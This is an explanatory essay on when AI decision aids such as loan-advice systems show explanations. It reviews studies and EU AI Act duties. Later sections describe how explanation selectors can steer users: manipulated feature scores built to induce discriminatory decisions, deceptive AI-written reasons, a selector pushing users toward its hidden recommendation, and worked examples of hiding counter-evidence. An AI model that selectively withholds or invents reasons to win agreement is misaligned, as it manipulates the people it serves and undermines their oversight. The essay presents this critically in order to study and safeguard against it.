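Even a shortened explanation takes up screen space on every application. A bank could instead leave most recommendations unexplained and add an explanation only when the loan officer seems to need one. The system has to detect that need before the officer decides. Researchers have tried several signals: the AI's confidence in its advice, the person's trust in the AI, the person's habits and available time, and the person's own request. The quiz selector learned how to use several signals like these together. Most of the rules below depend on only one or two, so it is easier to see where they go wrong.

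### The AI's confidence

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Most models can produce one with little extra computation, and they usually make more mistakes when the score is low. If explanations are most useful when advice is doubtful, a low score is a good reason to show an explanation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a rule based on this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The AI's advice came from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The researchers chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, because in most earlier experiments the AI had been much more accurate and people could do well just by copying it. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

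Everyone who got AI advice also saw the AI's confidence score, and one group saw only the advice and the score. A second group also saw an explanation for the AI's top answer, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument about a law question. A third saw explanations for the top two answers, so a review had highlights for both "positive" and "negative". The adaptive group saw an explanation for only the top answer when the AI was confident, and for the top two when it was not. For the reviews, the cut-off was the AI's median confidence, about 89%. Each group had about 100 people.

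No explanation policy, including the adaptive one, made people significantly more accurate than advice with a confidence score did on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, because when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its top answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

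The adaptive rule seemed to change behaviour as intended, since people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set. If a second explanation lowered agreement by 10 points on all 25, each person would on average reject 1.8 more pieces of right advice and only 0.7 more pieces of wrong advice. To raise accuracy, the second explanation would have to lower agreement with wrong advice at least 2.6 times as much as agreement with right advice. A low confidence score is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which seven of the 25 answers are wrong.

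### When the AI is confidently wrong

The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and its confidence was above the cut-off for one of them. On that review, the adaptive display showed a high confidence score and highlighted only the words that supported the wrong answer. Among participants who mentioned using the confidence score, about a quarter had their own cut-off for trusting the AI, usually between 80% and 100%, and one accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. The adaptive display therefore leaves out the opposing evidence when people are least likely to look for it.

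Average accuracy can hide this problem. The adaptive rule differs from always explaining both answers only in the 25 confident reviews, where it hides the counter-argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this makes people follow right advice 3 points more often and wrong advice 30 points more often. They gain 24 × 0.03 = 0.72 correct decisions from the right advice and lose 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 from the wrong advice. Their accuracy over the 50 reviews rises by 0.8 points, even though they accept the confident error far more often. The rule does harm overall if accepting that error is more than 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a piece of right advice.

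The share of errors made with high confidence, one in eight, is also fairly low. RoBERTa's original confidence scores were unreliable, and the researchers corrected them with reviews whose answers they knew. A bank can do the same with old loans, but the correction may stop working when the applicants change. More accurate models also make a larger share of their errors above a fixed confidence cut-off. Suppose a model is 97% confident about each of 900 applications and 65% confident about each of another 100, and both scores are accurate. It makes 27 mistakes in the first group and 35 in the second, so 44% of its mistakes appear without a counter-argument.

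Bansal and colleagues propose two other triggers that they didn't test. An AI system could argue against its own answer when it and the person have been agreeing very often, or it could explain its answer only when it disagrees with the person's first answer. The second wouldn't help an officer who has made the same mistake as the model.

### The user's trust

Trust here is a person's belief that the AI will help with the task. It can differ between two officers who see the same advice and the same confidence score. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that trust strongly predicted what people did when the AI contradicted their first decision. When doctors had low trust in the AI, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When they had high trust, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when they trusted it less.

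The researchers therefore tried to counter the person's current level of trust. When trust was low, the system showed a supporting explanation, which argued that the advice was right. When trust was high, it showed a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the advice might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds in advance for every possible answer, so a wrong recommendation could come with a convincing argument for it.

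Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they made a first decision, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence score, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. A rating below 5 triggered the supporting explanation, and one above 8 triggered the counter-explanation. Laypeople, in groups of 30, answered school science questions with an AI whose confidence was either accurate or too high. Doctors, in groups of 20, diagnosed invented patients.

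In low-trust moments, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. In high-trust moments, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Both comparisons are with people who saw only the advice and its confidence score. Showing one kind of explanation on every problem generally worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse in high-trust moments than people who never saw any.

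These results are promising, but random assignment doesn't guarantee that low-trust moments are comparable across groups. Explanations can change trust, so after the first few problems, those moments may involve different people and situations in each group. Comparing all the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed avoids this problem. Trust-based explanations also led to better results in those cases in nearly every setting, but the differences were smaller, and the researchers didn't test them for significance.

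Part of the effect may come from waiting, because people who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause without an explanation also reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. If the pause causes most of the reduction, a bank doesn't need to write counter-explanations.

The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024. It answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. One of the ten lines of reasoning could then serve as support for either the advice or the other answer. The table covers moments of low or high trust.

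| | Advice and confidence | With trust-based explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

This design brings back the problem with confidence. If all ten attempts reached the same wrong answer, none included reasoning for the other answer, so even the most trusting user saw no counter-explanation.

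The rule also depends on people reporting their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust instead, such as from how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings. No method scored above 0.50 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Trust may be even harder to estimate for an officer who doesn't get quick feedback on loans.

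High trust is sometimes justified. If the AI is much more accurate than the officer, a counter-explanation may lead the officer to abandon a well-founded habit of following the AI. The researchers suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability, but they leave that comparison to later work.

### The user's habits

Habits change more slowly than trust, so a system could measure them once and use the result for many decisions. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) based their rule for choosing what help to give partly on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The system could give no help, advice with an explanation, an explanation without the advice, or a button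 that revealed both.

Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed record of past decisions instead of experimenting on the current user. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help. They sorted the decisions into 64 situations, defined by the person's need for cognition and knowledge, the topic, and whether the AI was right. The rule for maximising accuracy gave people whichever kind of help had led to the most correct answers in that situation. With four kinds of help, there were 256 combinations of situation and help, and the record of about 3,400 decisions held an average of roughly 13 for each.

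In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate with the rule than with constant advice and explanations. In the second experiment, the rule also beat random choice and constant explanations without advice. Some groups outperformed the AI. In the second experiment, for example, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

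However, the rule used information that no bank would have: whether the AI was right in each case. It mostly withheld help when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A system with this information could correct the advice instead. The experiments therefore show how much people can gain from perfectly timed help, but not how well habits predict when people need it.

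The evidence for tailoring what people see to their need for cognition is weaker. The rules for people high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly when the aim was accuracy (*p* = 0.10). They did differ when the aim was to teach people the task, but in the second experiment the rule designed for learning did not significantly improve it. People low in need for cognition learned more from explanations without advice than from advice with explanations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong.

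A more direct measure is how often someone follows wrong advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues found in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) that people who over-relied most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Personality questionnaires, including one for need for cognition, did not significantly predict over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason report that Swaroop and colleagues used probe questions in 2025 to estimate how likely a person was to over-rely later.

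A bank could build such probes from old applications on which its model was wrong. Suppose half its officers follow 40% of wrong advice and the other half follow 60%. With 20 probes, the bank could place about four in five officers in the correct group, and with 40 probes about nine in ten. Waiting for errors to occur naturally would take much longer, since a model that is 90% accurate makes only 20 mistakes in 200 applications.

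### The user's time

Haste could be a useful signal because an officer with little time is more likely to accept advice unchecked. Swaroop and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI's advice always came with a short explanation and appeared either immediately or only after the person gave a first answer. In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and about half saw timers meant to make them hurry.

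| When the advice appeared | Bad advice followed, no timers | Bad advice followed, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

"Bad advice" includes medicines that worked but were not the best choice. Average accuracy was similar in all four groups, between 74% and 79%, and under time pressure people who saw the advice at once saved 14 seconds per puzzle. But under time pressure, those who tended to over-rely on the advice solved 55% of hard puzzles when they saw it at once and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. This suggests slowing down only people who over-rely, and only on hard cases, but the researchers found the pattern by exploring their data and did not test a rule based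 on it.

The presence of a timer is also an imperfect measure of haste. In the first experiment, the same people worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. After one timed block, they kept working quickly even without timers. Among people who began without timers, over-reliance in that first block did not predict their later over-reliance. An officer's reliance on the AI during a quiet morning may therefore be a poor predictor of their reliance on it during a busy afternoon.

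The same study found that, without time pressure, people followed bad immediate advice more often when it appeared on only some puzzles than when it appeared on all of them. The researchers call this a scarcity effect. The advice and its explanation always appeared together, so it is unclear whether limiting explanations alone would have the same effect. If so, explanations could be more persuasive when they are rare, including when the advice is wrong.

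That would also complicate the earlier argument for choosing case by case. In the inequality, the utility *u*(*c*, *s*) of a display is fixed for each officer and application. If the effect of an explanation depends on how often the officer sees explanations, a bank can't predict the results of selective display from records of officers who always saw them.

### The user's request

Letting people ask for an explanation seems to avoid this guesswork. The officer knows when a recommendation is puzzling, and loses no time reading unwanted explanations. Asking also takes a small effort, which may prompt the officer to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos included help on demand among their designs for making people think. These designs reduced over-reliance and helped people high in need for cognition the most.

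The later study by Buçinca and colleagues suggests one reason for that difference. When help was behind a button, people with a high need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people with a low need. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy rule often gave the second group the button, apparently because they used it so rarely that offering it was nearly the same as offering no help.

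This reluctance protects people from bad explanations but also makes them miss good ones. Suppose people reject 30% of wrong advice without an explanation, and that these click rates would also apply to a button that reveals only the explanation. If the explanation exposes errors and raises the rejection rate to 60% among those who open it, people high in need for cognition would reject about 46% of wrong advice and the others about 36%. If the explanation is merely persuasive and lowers the rate to 15% among those who open it, people high in need for cognition would reject about 22% and the others about 27%.

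People who most need an explanation will often fail to ask for it, because they have accepted a confident wrong answer and have no doubt to prompt a request. People who are in doubt don't always ask either. Of the participants whose comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, 13% said they went with the AI when they couldn't decide. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Such people may also see no reason to ask why the AI disagrees with them.

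The click rates don't settle the question, because need for cognition is not the same as need for an explanation. Some people who ignored the button may have already known the answer. A better test would record each person's answer before offering the button, then compare how often people asked for an explanation when that answer was right and when it was wrong.

Conversation with a language model is another form of explanation on request, since the user can object, compare alternatives or ask for more detail. According to research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, these conversations can help people rely on AI more appropriately than fixed explanations do, but they can also increase over-reliance when the AI is wrong. A user who asks for reasons when the model is wrong may only get more arguments for the mistake.

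### Which rules faced both alternatives

The next table shows which of these rules the researchers compared with never explaining and with always explaining.

| Rule | Against advice without further explanation | Against constant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence | Yes, no significant difference | Yes, no clear advantage |
| User's trust, one kind of explanation | Yes, better in moments of low or high trust | Yes, generally better |
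| User's trust, both kinds | Yes, better | No |
| User's trust, with LLaMA | Yes, better | No |
| User's habits and knowledge, and whether the AI was right | No | Yes, better |

Everyone in the second column's comparisons saw a confidence score, so even these are not strictly comparisons with advice alone. The score makes the baseline harder to beat, but the comparisons do not show whether the score, the explanation or both are worth showing. The table has no row for time pressure because Swaroop and colleagues did not test a rule that responded to it. It has no row for requests because the button in the experiments by Buçinca and her colleagues hid the advice as well as the explanation. A bank that always shows its recommendation and puts only the reasons behind a button would be using a different design.

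Of these signals, the researchers tested only trust with a language model's own answers. That test had 60 participants and no group that always saw explanations. A repeat with a current model should add that group and offer explanations for both answers. It should also report results separately for cases where the model was confident and wrong, because a rule based on trust could improve the average result without improving results in those cases.

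## When choosing explanations becomes steering the user

A system that can detect when a loan officer trusts the AI too much might also be able to detect when the officer is about to disagree with it, and choose explanations that prevent this. For example, if a model recommends refusing a loan because of a low income and a missing credit record, showing only the income makes the refusal look sounder than it is. Critics can therefore object that a selector that predicts a person's decision can change it without lying, by withholding true information. X-Selector is clearly open to this objection because it chooses explanations to bring each trader's order close to its own hidden recommendation.

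### Explanations designed to produce a decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested how well such predictions can steer people. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw an AI's prediction and a score for how strongly each fact or word supported or opposed it.

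The researchers first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the scores. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then used the network in reverse. For a case *x*, an AI prediction *y* and a target decision *t*, they searched for the scores *e*′ that minimise

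*L*(*H*(*x*, *y*, *e*′), *t*), subject to sign(Σ*e*′) = sign(*y*),

where *H* is the network's forecast of the person's decision and *L* measures how far that forecast is from the target. The condition means only that the scores must support the AI's prediction on balance. The search started from random numbers and never consulted the AI model, so the scores had no other connection with the model's reasons.

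In the hostile version, the scores were meant to make people discriminate, for example by predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. People who saw the manipulated scores treated the two groups less equally than people who saw ordinary SHAP or LIME scores. Their false-positive rates, such as the share of people wrongly expected to reoffend, were significantly less fair between groups in the income and reoffending tasks (*p* < 0.05). In the task about biased texts, the significant effect was on false negatives (*p* < 0.01), and the toxicity result was only marginal (*p* < 0.1).

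In the benign version, the target decision came from a statistical method that combined the AI's prediction with people's independent judgements and was generally more accurate than either. Scores designed to lead people to this decision significantly improved their accuracy in three of the four tasks, but not in the toxicity task, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. The researchers recruited the benign group separately, so this comparison is weaker than the one for the hostile version.

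People rated the manipulated scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice the manipulation. The similar ratings don't quite prove that, but they suggest a bank couldn't rely on its officers to complain.

The experiment shows what a designer can do by inventing scores. A selector that can only show or hide true explanations has much less freedom, so its influence is probably smaller. Li and Yin describe some earlier work that is closer to selection. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani misled people into trusting AI models by altering explanations by hand, for example by hiding sensitive attributes.

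### What false reasons add

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more a false AI verdict sways people when false reasons accompany it. In the preregistered experiment, 1,192 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About half the feedback was deliberately false.

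According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true because the organisation was launching a bus tour for another campaign, but even a real bus tour wouldn't show that it had announced the event.

| Effect on belief, in points on the scale | False verdict alone | Further change with false reasons |
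|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The verdict therefore accounted for about 70% of the combined effect in both rows, and the reasons accounted for the rest. People who scored well on a test of resisting their first answer were not significantly better protected. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines more when they saw deceptive reasons. But belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reasons wouldn't have established the verdict even if true.

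The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. The deceptive explanations did change ratings more, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. If people already leaned towards the truth, honest explanations also had less room to change their ratings. Some of the trivia labels look unreliable too. One example treats the correct statement that a plane's black box is bright orange as deceptive.

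Danry and colleagues warn that explanations can mislead by connecting correct facts in the wrong way. A system that selects explanations could do this by choosing which facts to show together. Danry and colleagues didn't test what happens when a system leaves out true reasons.

### Persuading with true statements

Economists have worked out how far someone can steer a person without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Only 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the full result of an investigation honestly, but may choose how to investigate. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of innocent ones. It points to guilt 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time, and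 half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The same logic applies to choosing explanations. Suppose AI advice is right half the time, and the user accepts it only when at least 60% confident that it is right. The system has a reassuring explanation that is true in every case, such as "The applicant's income is low for a loan of this size." It shows this explanation whenever the advice is right and in two thirds of cases when it is wrong. On seeing it, a user who knows the rule should believe that the advice is right with probability

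0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.60.

That is just enough for the user to accept the advice. The explanation appears in 0.5 + 0.333 = 83% of cases, so the user accepts 83% of the advice, although only half of all the advice is right.

If a user needs 60% confidence to accept advice, then accepting wrong advice must be 1.5 times as bad for them as accepting right advice is good, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. The last column of the next table uses these values and counts rejection as zero.

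| What the user learns | Advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Net value per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| The explanation, shown by the rule above | 83% | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Whether each piece of advice is right | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50 |

With the steering rule, the user makes more correct decisions than with no explanation but is no better off, because the mistakes are more serious and cancel out the gain. The rule would appear successful in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

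A system can steer the user even if, like all real systems, it can't identify exactly which advice is wrong. Suppose a confidence score divides the advice into two equal groups, one right 80% of the time and the other 20%. A user who saw the score would accept only the first group. If the system hides the score and shows the reassuring explanation for all of the first group and every second case in the other, the advice shown with an explanation is right 0.45/0.75 = 60% of the time. The user now accepts 75% of the advice instead of 50%.

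If the AI's advice is right 80% of the time, the same user accepts it without any explanation. A selector designed to increase agreement then gains nothing by showing reassuring explanations and does best by hiding warning signs. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 applications, the system finds a fact that counts against its own advice, and that the advice is right in only 8 of those 20. An officer who saw the fact would reject the advice in all 20 cases, which would avoid 12 mistakes but also discard 8 good recommendations. An officer who didn't see it would accept the advice every time. As models improve, hiding explanations may therefore matter more than showing them.

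### Do people read silence as bad news?

The theory of voluntary disclosure gives more reason for hope. It deals with someone who can hide facts but not falsify them, and who decides case by case what to reveal instead of committing to a rule. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published early versions in 1981.

Suppose a system's evidence comes in four equally common strengths, which mean that its advice is right 90%, 70%, 50% or 30% of the time. If the system shows only the strongest evidence, a user who sees none should assume the advice has a 50% chance of being right, the average of the other three. The system can therefore raise the user's confidence by also showing the 70% evidence. A user who sees none should then assume 40%, so the system has reason to show the 50% evidence too. That leaves only the weakest evidence hidden, and hiding it doesn't help the system because a user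 who sees nothing can infer the 30%.

People don't reliably reason this way. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the prediction in a simple laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). Players with private information revealed it only when it was favourable. Many of the players on the other side weren't suspicious enough of the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

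Loan officers would probably find this harder, because they wait years for feedback and may not know that there was anything to leave out. A missing explanation can also mean opposite things in different systems. If a bank shows counter-arguments only when the AI's confidence is low, a missing counter-argument is a good sign. Tetlock and Boettger's experiments on irrelevant facts suggest a third reading, that people assume whatever is left out doesn't matter.

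### Why selection can still be legitimate

Defenders of selection can reply that every display involves selection, since even a full bar chart depends on someone's choice of method, order and scale. Full displays also influence people, as the apartment experiments showed. On this view, influence is unavoidable and should be judged by whether it serves the user's goal or someone else's.

Lai and colleagues offer a good example of selection that serves the reader. Their software predicts which words a person would consider relevant to the task, whereas the network that Li and Yin trained predicts what the person will decide. Only predicting the decision lets a designer steer people toward a particular one. In the second film-review study, selection lowered the share of AI advice that people followed. Lai and colleagues prefer greying words out to deleting them, and want users to have some control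 over the selection.

Even well-meant trimming can make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a full bar chart for a loan refusal contains these invented scores.

| Fact about the applicant | Effect on the model's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Missing credit record | 45 points towards refusal |
| Low income | 12 points towards refusal |
| Large loan | 8 points towards refusal |
| Savings | 15 points towards approval |
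| Steady job | 10 points towards approval |

If the selector hides only the missing record, the remaining bars add up to 20 points for refusal and 25 for approval, and an officer might notice that they don't support the recommendation. If the selector also hides the savings and the job, the officer sees only income and loan size, which both favor refusal. Those two bars are accurate, but showing them alone gives the officer a false impression of why the model recommended refusal. The chart would also pass the consistency test that Li and Yin used, since its scores favor refusal on balance.

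Adding a bar for "other factors" doesn't fully solve this problem. The hidden facts add up to 45 − 25 = 20 points towards refusal, so the new bar would be less than half as long as the longest bar it replaces. The designer would have to show the hidden reasons for and against refusal separately, as 45 and 25 points.

### Possible safeguards

Giving people access to the rest of the explanation makes steering harder, but only if they look. The two click rates in the exercise study by Buçinca and colleagues were 21% and 52%. If users of the steering rule opened the hidden material at those rates and always found any error there, the share of wrong advice they accepted would fall from 67% to about 53% or 32%. Real rates might be lower, because a reassuring explanation gives people less reason to look. Greying out is safer because nobody has to click anything. Access also lets an auditor compare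 what officers saw with what they could have seen. But with a language model, there may be no complete explanation to open unless the designer also asks for the case against the advice.

Disclosing the selection rule doesn't prevent steering either. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge knows the rule and still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. But disclosure limits the harm, because users who know the rule and reason correctly can't do worse than they would by ignoring the explanation. If users wrongly took the reassuring explanation as proof that the advice was right, the system could show it every time and they would accept all the advice. With the values used earlier, they would lose 50 × 1.5 − 50 = 25 points per 100 decisions.

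That protection requires a rule people can use. Nobody could work out what X-Selector's choice among 512 combinations implies about a forecast. A bank could instead tell officers how often the advice has been right when a particular explanation appeared. In the steering example, the officer would see the figure they need, "right 60% of the time". The bank would have to calculate these rates from old applications and update them whenever the model or selector changed.

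Rewarding the selector for good outcomes instead of agreement addresses its incentive to steer the user. If the reward accounts for the harm from each kind of mistake, a selector that could detect wrong advice would not be rewarded for reassuring the user about it. This is the most important of the three safeguards, but it doesn't make explanations faithful. Li and Yin made up their benign scores, which were also meant to produce good decisions. An officer who relied on them might decide well and then give the applicant reasons that had played no part in the AI's recommendation.

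A better design would reward good outcomes but let the selector choose only from explanations that someone had already checked for faithfulness. The selector could still show the officer a misleading part of a faithful explanation, so the officer would need a way to see the hidden reasons. The designer would also have to decide whose outcomes count, because a selector trained to maximise the bank's profit might treat applicants unfairly.

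### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law separates what a system's user needs to know from what the person affected can demand. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that develops such a system the provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, the deployer.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. Article 14, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, interpret the output correctly and decide not to follow it. Under Article 26, which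 Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, the bank must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers the loan applicant. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies to decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical impact, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent right.

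An amendment published in July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who it is for | Date for a credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency and instructions | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
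| Article 14, design for human oversight | Provider | People who oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | Deployer | Person affected | 2 August 2026 on the wording, but see below |

The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether an applicant can use the right before December 2027. High-risk systems in use before the postponed rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Adding a selector to an old system might count as such a change. Old systems intended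 for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

These articles don't seem to require showing the officer a full explanation in every case, so selective display can be lawful. A selector designed to maximise agreement would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because it could hide information the officer needs to reject bad advice.

The officer needs information before the decision to test the advice, while the applicant needs an explanation afterwards to understand or challenge the result. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge AI decisions effectively. Three bars that helped an officer may not let an applicant do that. The decision may also have depended on something the officer found in the file that the model never used.

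A bank that shows its officers selected explanations should keep the full explanation, a record of what each officer saw, and the officer's own reasons for the decision. If software chose which of the model's reasons the officer could see, that choice was arguably part of the AI system's role in the decision, and the bank should tell the applicant about it.
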